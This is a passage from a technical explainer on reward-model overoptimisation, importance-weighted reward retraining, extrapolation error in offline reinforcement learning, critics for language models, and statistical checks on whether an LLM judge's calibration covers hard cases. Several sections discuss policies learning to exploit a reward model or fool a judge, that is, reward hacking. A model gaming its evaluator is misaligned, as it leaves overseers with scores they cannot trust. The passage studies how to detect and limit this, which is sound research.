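Positivity formally holds here, because a language model gives every text a probability above zero. But a text that π¹ would write once in a billion samples still isn't in the data. In the straight-line example, labels between 0 and 1 can't produce the falling line however we weight them.

Even with good overlap, large weights add noise. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that is proportional to the largest possible weight. The bound's sampling term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping that term the same takes four times as many labels.

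Best-of-64 is a mild change of policy, at 3.17 nats. Reweighting single answers to match it reduces their effective number to 3.1% of the total. Each pair's weight is the product of two such weights, so the effective number of pairs is about 0.1% of the total, or about 270 out of 278,000. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy by tens of nats, and exact weights would then leave almost no effective data.

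Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights heavily. They first replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% π¹ and 10% πⁱ, which limits each ratio to 10. Then they raise each ratio to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 10^0.001, or 1.002, and a pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the new policy still gets a weight of 0.90. The retrained reward model is thus trained on nearly the same data, in nearly the same proportions, as the original.

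It is therefore doubtful that importance weighting produced most of the gain. The ablations, each a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, point the same way:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6% |
| With the value model reset | 60.0% |
| With the KL penalty moved to the current policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, 3 rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the penalty while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Part of this may be because the ordinary run's penalty was too strong. A weaker penalty improved that run's gold score, though no strength tested matched the full method. The estimate for the remaining 4.2 points comes from comparing single runs. The ablations also don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter.

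Testing different exponents did not settle this either. Win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with no clear trend. The toy problem, which used exact weights, remains the best evidence that the correction works as the theory describes.

### New answers and new labels

The alternative is to collect data from the policy as it changes during training. Some methods do this by sampling new answers without collecting new human judgements. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented one such method, by Lang and colleagues, which groups the policy's answers to a prompt by meaning, labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from another group, and trains the reward model on these synthetic preferences. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four settings (57.1% against 62.9%, 72.8% against 80.5%, and 60.8% against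 66.1%) and better in the fourth (23.6% against 21.3%). The synthetic labels cover the policy's new answers, but the method relies on the most common answer being right. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its most common answer may be one that scores well without being right.

Fresh labels from the oracle avoid this assumption. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict how much they would help. Suppose developers train a new reward model k times, at equal steps along the way to a total distance d. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score rises by

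βd ln k.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single reward model brings a gain of at most 1.79, at d = 4.5, and this falls to 1.35 by d = 8. With four reward models, each used for a distance of 2, the predicted gain at d = 8 is 5.78. The formula restarts the curve in its steep early part with each new reward model, so it predicts ever larger gains from ever smaller steps, which can't be true. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance and did not test it. Their prediction also applies only to the decline that β describes, because the loss from random error in α returns with every new reward model.

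### A frozen reward that stayed below the truth

Overoptimisation doesn't appear in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward came from a 26-billion-parameter model that read each solution and returned the probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated this probability with two parameters, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models and then froze.

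Training ran for 100 steps of 256 solutions each. All 25,600 solutions were checked against an answer key that played no part in the reward. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct solutions, so the mean residual was small, positive and nearly constant. The policy's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%.

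This is good evidence that a frozen evaluator can stay accurate while a policy learns from it, but the run was short. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on up to 300,000 samples, about 12 times as many as this run used. Gao and colleagues' curves also rise before they fall, so a short run may end well before the peak. The judge had 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation. The policy's small size may matter less, since Gao and colleagues' policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same divergence.

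The task also helped, because a maths answer is right or wrong whatever its style, and a strong judge can check the working. The same judge was less reliable on code, even when no policy had been trained against it. Only 74% of the programs to which it gave an uncalibrated score above 0.9 were correct.

The reward may have been too low for reasons that have little to do with resisting exploitation. Only 36% of the solutions in the calibration set were correct. When the share of correct answers changes, a calibration function tends to pull its estimates towards the old share, as in the earlier comparison with Rogan-Gladen. This policy was probably right far more than 36% of the time, so we would expect its reward to be too low. A small amount of exploitation could then raise the reward without pushing it above the true value. The gap between the reward and the true value varied by only 0.02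 over the whole run, which is better evidence of resistance to exploitation than the reward being too low.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps only on problems that it usually failed, rewarding it with the judge's probability plus partial credit for correct early steps. Just 17% of its solutions were correct, a lower share than in the calibration set, and this time the judge's average probability was too high, at 0.28. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to fool it. The judge's estimates were too high because its calibration did not suit problems this hard.

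The policy still gained 1.9 points on the held-out test, compared with 3.1 for the answer key, though with one run each the difference could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the calibration on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but have not yet tried this. On code, a refit with 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 14.2% to 9.0%, so their proposed refit may only partly correct the error.

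## Why do value models overrate actions missing from their data?

A value model's errors can spread from state to state because developers train it partly on its own predictions, whereas a reward model's training targets for other answers stay the same when it misjudges one. This spread does the most damage in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try new ones.

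### The Bellman update

An action-value model, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows if an agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy π. Each record in the data holds a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The Bellman update moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where γ is the discount factor. The data supply r and s′, but the next action, π(s′), comes from the policy in training. If nobody ever took that action in s′, the target contains an extrapolated value. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the second term becomes γ max Q(s′, a′).

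Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the data contain only short steps, with an estimated value of 5. The network's extrapolated value for a jump from that state is 8. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, whereas using the recorded action would give 5.95.

### How small errors become large ones

Extrapolated values can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum, as best-of-n sampling does, favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 1.54.

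Missing data determine which actions are overrated. If five of the ten actions are common in the data and have errors of 0.1, while the other five are absent and still have errors of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.17 and belongs to an absent action about 95% of the time. The policy therefore tends to choose the actions with the least evidence.

The Bellman update then passes the error to earlier states. Suppose each update adds an overestimate of 0.1 to whatever error it inherits from the next state. With a discount of 0.99, the total approaches

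0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

The error is 0.96 ten steps before the end of a task and 6.3 a hundred steps before it. Checking updates one at a time would reveal only the 0.1 error in each.

An agent that can still act corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting less reward than predicted. Overestimates can even help it by leading it to explore. A model trained on a fixed dataset gets no new rewards to correct the estimate.

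### Three experiments with fixed data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem extrapolation error. They tested for it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm that trains a value model together with a policy for choosing the actions with the highest predicted value. In each experiment, one agent collected data by acting, and a second agent learned only from those data.

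The first dataset held a million steps from an agent whose actions included a lot of random noise, to make the data as varied as possible. The second agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had collected the data. Another dataset held a million steps from a trained expert. With this data, the second agent soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

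Two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, but the second did much worse in every trial. The only important difference was that the data came from the first agent's actions. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and the result entered the data. The second agent's actions never entered the data, so its overestimates were not tested in this way.

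Fujimoto and colleagues also name two causes that apply even to recorded actions. When outcomes are random, a few records may misrepresent what usually happens next. The other is covariate shift, where situations common in the data may be rare under the new policy.

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions that the data contain for that state. In the robot example, this makes the target 5.95. They prove that when outcomes are not random, a policy that stays within the recorded states and actions can be evaluated without extrapolation error, even if each action appears only once.

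A robot's joint movements vary continuously, so the robot almost never repeats an action exactly. For continuous actions, the method trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With a single proposal and no adjustment, the agent imitates the data. More proposals and larger adjustments bring it closer to ordinary Q-learning.

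The constrained method was the only one tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every experiment, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation did better than the constrained method on pure expert data. But on flawed demonstrations, where the expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise, the constrained method did much better than the noisy demonstrator, while imitation and the standard algorithms did poorly.

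*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern on Atari games with data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that supplied their data, and a discrete-action version of the constrained method beat them all.

### The concentrability coefficient

A standard measure of how well data cover a policy is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability of a state and action under the policy and their probability in the data:

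C = max π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where π(s, a) and μ(s, a) are these two probabilities. It is the largest importance weight.

Suppose a state has two actions, and the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the target policy takes A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ratios are 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for B, and C is the larger of the two, 8. For a policy that always takes B, C = 10. If the data contained no B, C would be infinite for any policy that ever takes B.

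The mean squared error under the target policy is at most the coefficient C times the mean squared error on the data. With C = 8, a typical error of 0.1 on the data could grow to 0.28 under the target policy. This worst case occurs when all the error is on B.

### Why covering one good policy can be enough

Plain maximisation picks the policy with the highest estimated value out of all policies, so it can choose a poorly covered one whose value was overestimated by chance. It is safe only if the data cover every policy it might choose. Pessimism weakens this requirement by ranking policies by the low end of their plausible values.

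Suppose the estimate V̂(π) for each policy is within u(π) of its true value V(π). The pessimistic score, V̂(π) − u(π), is then never above the true value. If π̂ is the policy with the highest score, then for any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − u(π) ≥ V(π) − 2u(π).

The first step holds because the score is a lower bound, the second because π̂ has the highest score, and the third because V̂(π) is at least V(π) − u(π). So the chosen policy is at most 2u(π) worse than π. If the data cover one good policy well, its u is small, so the chosen policy can't be much worse, however uncertain the others are.

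For example, suppose action A has an estimated value of 0.60 ± 0.05, and action B, which nobody has tried, has an estimated value of 0.90 ± 0.90. A policy that maximises estimated value chooses B. If B is really worth 0.30, this choice loses about half the value of A. A pessimistic policy subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, which gives 0.55 for A and 0 for B, so it chooses A.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) apply this argument to reward models. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Ordinary training uses only the weights that best fit the comparisons. Their pessimistic version scores each policy by the lowest average reward it would get under any weights that remain plausible given the comparisons. Responses with features that the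 comparisons rarely tested have a wide range of plausible rewards, so policies that favor them get low scores.

In one problem with only four actions, the policy chosen by ordinary training provably loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons.

Even with unlimited data on other actions, the ordinary method can overrate an action that rarely appears. Suppose an action appears in only one comparison, against the best action, and its true reward is lower by 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it still has a 27% chance of winning. If it does, training raises its reward as far as the model allows, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose it.

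Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis justifies the KL penalty. That penalty is only a rough substitute for pessimism, because it does not depend on whether the reward model is uncertain about the answers the policy has moved towards. This may be why the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments.

### Conservative Q-learning and the cost of pessimism

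The uncertainty of a large neural network is hard to calculate. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, avoids the calculation by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (squared Bellman error).

The penalty lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises those of actions in the data. The Bellman error limits how far the values of actions in the data can move, but it doesn't limit the values of missing actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore concludes that the penalty should mostly lower values that were too high because of extrapolation.

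Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. They also compared predicted values with actual returns on three tasks. Conservative Q-learning's predictions were below the returns on all three, while the other methods tended to overestimate.

It helped most on data from a mixture of policies. In the Hopper task, on data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. In the HalfCheetah task, on data from a single mediocre policy, it scored 44.4 and the best earlier method scored 45.5.

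The cost is that good but rare actions look worse than they are. Without sampling error, a policy's value in a one-step problem is too low by α times

Σ π(a)² / μ(a) − 1,

where the sum runs over the actions. This is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. It is zero for the policy that produced the data and grows quickly when a policy favours rare actions.

Return to the data with 90% A and 10% B, and suppose A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1.0. With α = 0.1, conservative Q-learning would rate four policies like this:

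| Policy | True value | Penalty | Conservative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| B 10% of the time (as in the data) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B 32.5% of the time | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The third policy has the highest conservative value of any mixture, so the method would choose it and give up a third of the available reward. This would happen even if B's 10% share amounted to 100,000 records, because the penalty depends on B's share of the data, not the number of records. With α = 0.01, the method would always take B. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the data grow, so a developer with plenty of data should use a smaller α.

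Experiments show the same drawback. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data in two walking and running tasks and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share increased. Expert actions are then rarer in the data, so a policy that copies them receives a larger penalty.

### When good features and coverage are not enough

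Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value can require a very large dataset, even when the features describe the value of every policy exactly and the data cover all of those features evenly. With d features and tasks of H steps, any method may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate the value to within a constant error. Under the same conditions, a reward model that judges single answers could learn accurate rewards from a moderate number of labels.

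The proof constructs a task in which errors grow at every step. Take d = 8 and H = 10. Each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which doesn't. Each ordinary state has its own feature (the other four features belong to a second action). The special state has half of each ordinary state's feature, so its feature vector is (½, ½, ½, ½) and its value is half the sum of the four ordinary values. If each ordinary state is worth v, the special state is worth 2v.

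One action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step. The value and any error in it therefore double with each step back from the end, growing by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten steps.

The only information in the data about the policy's value comes from the rewards in the last step's ordinary states. Each reward is +1 or −1, like a coin toss. The policy is worth 0 if the true average of these rewards is 0, and 1 if it is 1/1,024. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 1,024² records, or about a million, which is (8/2)¹⁰. With 20 features instead of 8, it would take about ten billion.

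The data in this task cover every feature but never include the special states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Checking only the range of each feature would miss this problem. Pessimism doesn't solve it, because the same limit applies to finding a nearly optimal policy.

Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that remove the difficulty. The first is that the data closely match the policy at every step. Their error bound multiplies the mismatch factors of all the steps, so even a factor of 1.1 per step grows to 117 over 50 steps. The second is that a Bellman update of any function built from the features gives a function the same features can express exactly. This is a much stronger requirement than that the features can express the true values, and would be hard to verify for a neural network.

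### Value models for language models

For a language model solving a maths problem, the state is the problem plus the solution so far, and the value is the probability that the model will finish with the right answer. Developers use the term "critic" for a value model used in training.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains critics in a way that avoids both steps of the failure described above. The training target is the final result of the solution, so it contains no prediction by the critic. Training subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward as a baseline, instead of having the policy search for states that the critic rates highly.

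Suppose a partial solution has a true success rate of 0.5, but the critic predicts 0.8. A correct finish then counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is still 1, so on average the policy learns the same preference. The critic's error makes training noisier, but it doesn't reward the policy for reaching states that the critic overrates.

Extrapolation can still make the predictions wrong. The usual critic, called discriminative, reads a partial solution and returns one number. Shan and colleagues compared it with a generative critic, which first writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained both on partial solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar problems. To measure the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it many times (16 in the main test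 set) and counted the correct answers. The mean squared errors were:

| Test problems | Discriminative critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training problems | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (general science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The largest reduction was on AIME 2024, where the typical error fell from 23 to 16 percentage points. Shan and colleagues conclude that the generative critic generalises better, and its advantage is indeed larger on all three unfamiliar test sets.

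However, both critics had lower errors on AIME and GPQA than on familiar problems, so these errors don't show how much unfamiliarity reduces either critic's accuracy. The model solves few AIME problems, so most true values are probably close to zero, and a critic can get a low error by predicting failure nearly every time. The high errors on easier problems fit this explanation, because a critic that usually predicts failure would underrate solutions that are likely to succeed. This remains a guess, because squared errors don't show whether the critics' predictions were too high or too low. The mean residual on each test set would show the direction of the error.

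The discriminative critic didn't improve as its size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and its error varied a lot between training runs. The generative critic improved steadily. Shan and colleagues explain this with a result from complexity theory: some value functions need a long sequence of calculations, which a network can't do in a single pass but can do by writing out intermediate steps. The theory concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't prove that estimating the value of maths solutions needs such a sequence, but the scaling results are what we would expect from it.

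Despite its general ability, GPT-5, which was not trained for this task, predicted success less accurately than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Its mean squared error on familiar problems was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. GPT-5 may judge a solution well but still predict poorly how often a much weaker model would complete it. Giving both critics that model's size and recent success rate reduced the error from 0.164 to 0.129 for GPT-5 and from 0.058 to 0.051 for the trained critic.

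If a developer used a critic to pick the highest-scoring of several possible next steps, the value of the chosen step would usually be lower than its score suggests, for the same reason as in the example with ten actions. In a test with eight candidates, the step the generative critic scored highest was the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the discriminative critic and 12.5% for a random choice.

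Better value estimates improved the trained policy slightly. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 51.9% in a single run with the generative critic, 50.9% across three runs with a discriminative critic, and 50.0% across three runs of GRPO, which has no critic. The best discriminative run reached 51.2%. Each training step with the generative critic took about twice as much computation as with the discriminative critic.

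With language models, developers can also measure values directly by restarting the model from any partial solution. VinePPO, a 2025 method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, finishes each partial solution several times and uses the share of correct answers as its value. This eliminates extrapolation error and leaves only sampling error, but Shan and colleagues estimate that it would take about twice as much computation per training step as their generative critic. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, need less computation once trained. Some learn from similar repeated completions, so their scores reflect how often the model that produced those completions succeeded from each step. If developers keep such a reward model fixed while the policy improves, it will underrate steps from which only the improved policy can reach a correct answer.

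## How can one check that a calibration set covers the hard cases?

A hard case is one on which the evaluator's errors are larger than average, so identifying one for certain requires an oracle label. Teams usually start by checking the scores and texts of the target policy's outputs, which they already have. These checks can find outputs that look unlike the labelled ones, but teams need new labels to tell whether the evaluator scores those outputs accurately.

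### Comparing scores

The quickest check is to count how many target scores fall outside the labelled range. If the labelled scores run from 0.30 to 0.85 and 120 of 1,000 target outputs score outside that range, the out-of-range share is 12%. Landesberg and Narayan combine this share with the slope of the calibration function in the lowest and highest tenth of the labelled scores. If more than 5% of target scores are out of range and the function is flat at its ends, they report only rankings and bounds, not a policy value.

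If oracle labels are between 0 and 1, 5% of outputs can shift the policy value by at most 0.05. But Landesberg and Narayan set their default thresholds for evaluations meant to detect differences of about 0.02 between policies. They permit an error two and a half times that large, so a limit of 2% would suit these evaluations better.

The slope condition is harder to defend. Isotonic regression repeats its last value for scores beyond the labelled range. This is probably a worse guess if quality was still rising steeply at the last label than if it had levelled off, yet the rule accepts the estimate in the steep case, even with 30% of scores out of range.

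The out-of-range share also depends on the number of labels. If m labels come from the same distribution as the target scores, they split that distribution into m + 1 parts of equal average probability, two of which lie outside the labels' range. The expected share is therefore 2/(m + 1), or 3.9% for 50 labels. Even when the distributions match, the share exceeds 5% about 28% of the time with 50 labels and about 4% with 100.

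The check misses scores that are inside the range of labeled scores but have few labels near them, because a single label at 0.99 extends the range to 0.99. This happened with the deliberately buggy Python programs, where about a tenth of the labels represented almost a third of the programs.

Comparing whole distributions catches this. Landesberg and Narayan sort the scores into bins and compute the Bhattacharyya affinity,

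A = Σ √(p_b q_b),

where p_b and q_b are the shares of labelled and target scores in bin b. The affinity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no bin, and their default minimum is 0.85. Suppose low, middle and high scores make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the labelled cases, but 20%, 30% and 50% of the target outputs. Then A = √0.12 + √0.09 + √0.05 = 0.87, which passes, although a tenth of the labels supports half of the estimate. The effective sample size is 35% of the labels, which also passes their minimum of 30%.

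These two limits were chosen for reweighting logged answers, where a mismatch makes the weights unstable. A calibration function doesn't need matching distributions if it has enough labels at every score, so a team that only wants to calibrate should count the labels in each tenth of the target's scores. Neither the label count nor the affinity would detect the flattering answers in the first example, because they all score 0.8, the same as the plain ones.

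Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such distances predict a calibrated judge's error. They fitted calibrations for 13 language-model judges on one task, such as grade-school maths, and applied them to another, such as summarisation, in 1,176 combinations of judge, pair of tasks and answer-writing model. In the main analysis of 448 combinations, the distance between the two score distributions did not predict the error, with an estimated effect of −0.10 (95% interval −0.34 to +0.28). The interval is wide because each task had only 40 answers, so a moderate effect remains possible.

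### Comparing texts

A classifier trained to tell labelled cases from target outputs, like the one used earlier to estimate importance weights, can find differences that don't show up in the score. The team measures its performance on held-out cases with the AUROC, the chance that it rates a random target output as more target-like than a random labelled case. An AUROC of 0.5 means it can't tell them apart. The classifier would detect the flattering answers because their wording differs from the plain ones'.

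The AUROC of a classifier trained to tell target outputs from labelled cases can miss a rare kind of case. Suppose 98% of target outputs are indistinguishable from the labelled cases and 2% are of a kind missing from the labelled set. Even a classifier that recognises all of the 2% reaches an AUROC of only 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. A team looking for hard cases should therefore read the target outputs that the classifier most confidently separates from the labelled cases, and not rely on the overall AUROC.

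The classifier also reacts to differences that don't matter, such as a new policy's fondness for bullet points. In Afrin and Shihab's test, the median AUROC was 1.0, so the check would have raised an alarm for most pairs of tasks. Yet when they fitted temperature scaling, a calibration with one parameter, to one task, it made the judge's error on the other task worse only 13% of the time. The calibrated probabilities were still poor, with an average calibration error of 0.28, so the alarms were not false. They just couldn't separate the transfers that helped from those that did harm. (The 1.0 is also less impressive than it sounds. Afrin and Shihab trained each classifier on about 40 texts without cross-fitting, and a model with hundreds of word features can separate 40 texts whatever they contain.)

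A team can check each target output separately by using an embedding model, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and measuring how far the output lies from its nearest labelled case. To set a threshold, the team can measure the distance from each labelled case to its nearest other labelled case, then flag target outputs beyond the 95th percentile of those distances. This would catch a few legal questions in a set of cookery questions, but it would miss errors such as the misplaced decimal point in the earlier medical answer.

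Whether a distance check flags a hard case depends on the distance used. In the earlier example, the polished but inaccurate answer and the polished, accurate one are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.1 from the average answer. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation between polish and accuracy, is 9.5 for the inaccurate answer and 1.5 for the accurate one. But this works only if the embedding captures accuracy, and if it did so reliably, the team would have little need for an oracle.

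The last of the unlabelled checks is disagreement among an ensemble. The team trains several reward models, or prompts several judges, and computes the variance of their scores for each output. If three models give an unfamiliar legal answer 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, at least two of them are wrong. If they give 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, they may be right or may share an error. For K models with scores f₁ to f_K and average score f̄,

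average of (f_k − Y)² = (f̄ − Y)² + average of (f_k − f̄)².

The left side is the models' average squared error, and disagreement measures only the last term. If the true label in the second case is 0.5, that term is 0.00007 and the other term is 0.09, so disagreement measures less than a thousandth of the error.

Models trained on the same labels often share errors. In the earlier example of detailed answers, straight lines fitted to different large samples would agree closely at x = 2 and all be wrong. Adding a quadratic to the ensemble would expose the error. An ensemble of different kinds of model is therefore a better check than one model trained from several random starting points.

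### Why unlabelled outputs can't reveal a mapping shift

Liu, Shi and Sun's example of the South African president shows why coverage is hard to check. An answer naming Jacob Zuma was right until 2018 and wrong afterwards. The oracle label changed, but the prompt, the answer, its embedding and the scores of every judge with out-of-date knowledge stayed the same.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general point with two imaginary worlds. Suppose that all target outputs have the same text and score, and that 25% of them are correct in one world and 75% in the other. A procedure that uses only old labels and unlabelled target outputs receives identical data in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate q. Its errors, |q − 0.25| and |q − 0.75|, add up to at least 0.5, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one of the worlds, however much unlabelled data it has.

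Assumptions about how the data shifted can make it possible to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data, but different assumptions give different estimates. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, unlabelled data determine the new accuracy only if these assumptions and the old labels together leave one possible relation between inputs and labels. In its example, someone who knows that either the mix of inputs or the mix of labels changed, but not which, can't determine the new accuracy.

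In the earlier comparison, a pass rate of 72% gave a policy value of 0.575 with the calibration function and 0.70 with Rogan-Gladen. The first estimate is right if each verdict is still as likely to be correct as it was on the calibration set, and the second is right if the judge's error rates haven't changed. The unlabelled data fit both assumptions, so they can't be used to tell which estimate is right.

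A change in the text can be a sign of a mapping shift, because a policy that writes in a new style often changes what a score means. But the text doesn't show how large the shift is, or whether the judge now overrates or underrates the answers. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the judge's error on 16 labelled answers from the new task was the only measure that predicted error for both of the models whose answers they tested.

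### Testing the mean residual

The simplest check that uses new labels is to test whether the target policy's mean residual is zero. The team obtains oracle labels for a random sample of the target policy's outputs, averages the residuals and divides the average by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the sample size. A result beyond ±1.96 is evidence of bias at the usual 5% level.

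To detect a true mean residual four times out of five, its size has to be at least

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. They also tighten the significance level when they test several policies, to 1.25% for four. The smallest residuals that the test detects with 80% power are:

| New labels | s = 0.2, one policy | s = 0.2, four policies | s = 0.4, one policy |
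|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The last column is typical of pass-or-fail labels when about 80% of outputs pass. With 100 labels, the test would have detected the residual of −0.065 on GPT-4o-mini's programs only about 38% of the time. Even with s = 0.2, a team would need about 780 labels to detect a residual of 0.02, the difference for which Landesberg and Narayan set their other thresholds. Their recommended sample is large enough to catch large failures, such as the policy told to be unhelpful, but too small to certify a comparison between policies with similar scores.

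These figures do not include error in the calibration function itself. If the function was fitted to 100 labels with the same spread, its average also has a standard error of about 0.02, and the smallest residual that 100 new labels can detect rises from 0.056 to 0.079. Landesberg and Narayan account for this error by refitting the calibration several times, leaving out part of the labels each time, and including the resulting variation in the test.

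A calibration can still be biased when a test finds no statistically significant residual. With 100 labels and an average residual of −0.03, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.01, so the team can't rule out a bias of −0.07. A better check is to set the largest acceptable bias in advance and require the whole interval to lie within that limit. If the limit is ±0.05 and the true average residual is zero, the calibration passes 41% of the time with 100 labels and 88% with 200.

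Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, makes the same point about sharing one Rogan-Gladen correction between two models. The proposed check computes J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, separately on each model's labelled answers. A difference whose interval includes zero is a necessary condition for sharing, but not a sufficient one. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, two judges gave these results:

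| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

The check correctly indicates that a correction should not be shared in biology, where a shared correction ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Mistral Large passes the check in maths, but its interval includes a difference of 0.25, so the pass is only weak evidence that sharing is safe there.

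A team should compare the judge's two error rates separately, because J can be exactly the same for two models even when the error rates differ. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the first model, and the reverse on the second. J is 0.6 for both. If half of the second model's answers are correct, the judge passes 40% of them, and the first model's correction gives an estimated share of correct answers of (0.4 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.17 instead of 0.50.

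Afrin and Shihab tried to replace the test with a guarantee. Their certificate takes the difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks, then subtracts any change in the average calibrated score, any mean residual on the old task and a margin for sampling error. If the remainder exceeds 0.10, then with 95% confidence the calibration error on the new task does too. The certificate never raised a false alarm in their simulations, but with 1,024 labels per task it detected only 13% of the calibrations whose error exceeded 0.10.

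At 1,024 labels, the formula's sampling margins add up to 0.33, so the certificate can detect only differences above 0.43. A plain test of the mean residual on the same number of pass-or-fail labels would detect a shift of about 0.04. Testing with labels is therefore still worthwhile, because the certificate's low power comes mostly from its worst-case margins and its indirect comparison through the old task's accuracy.

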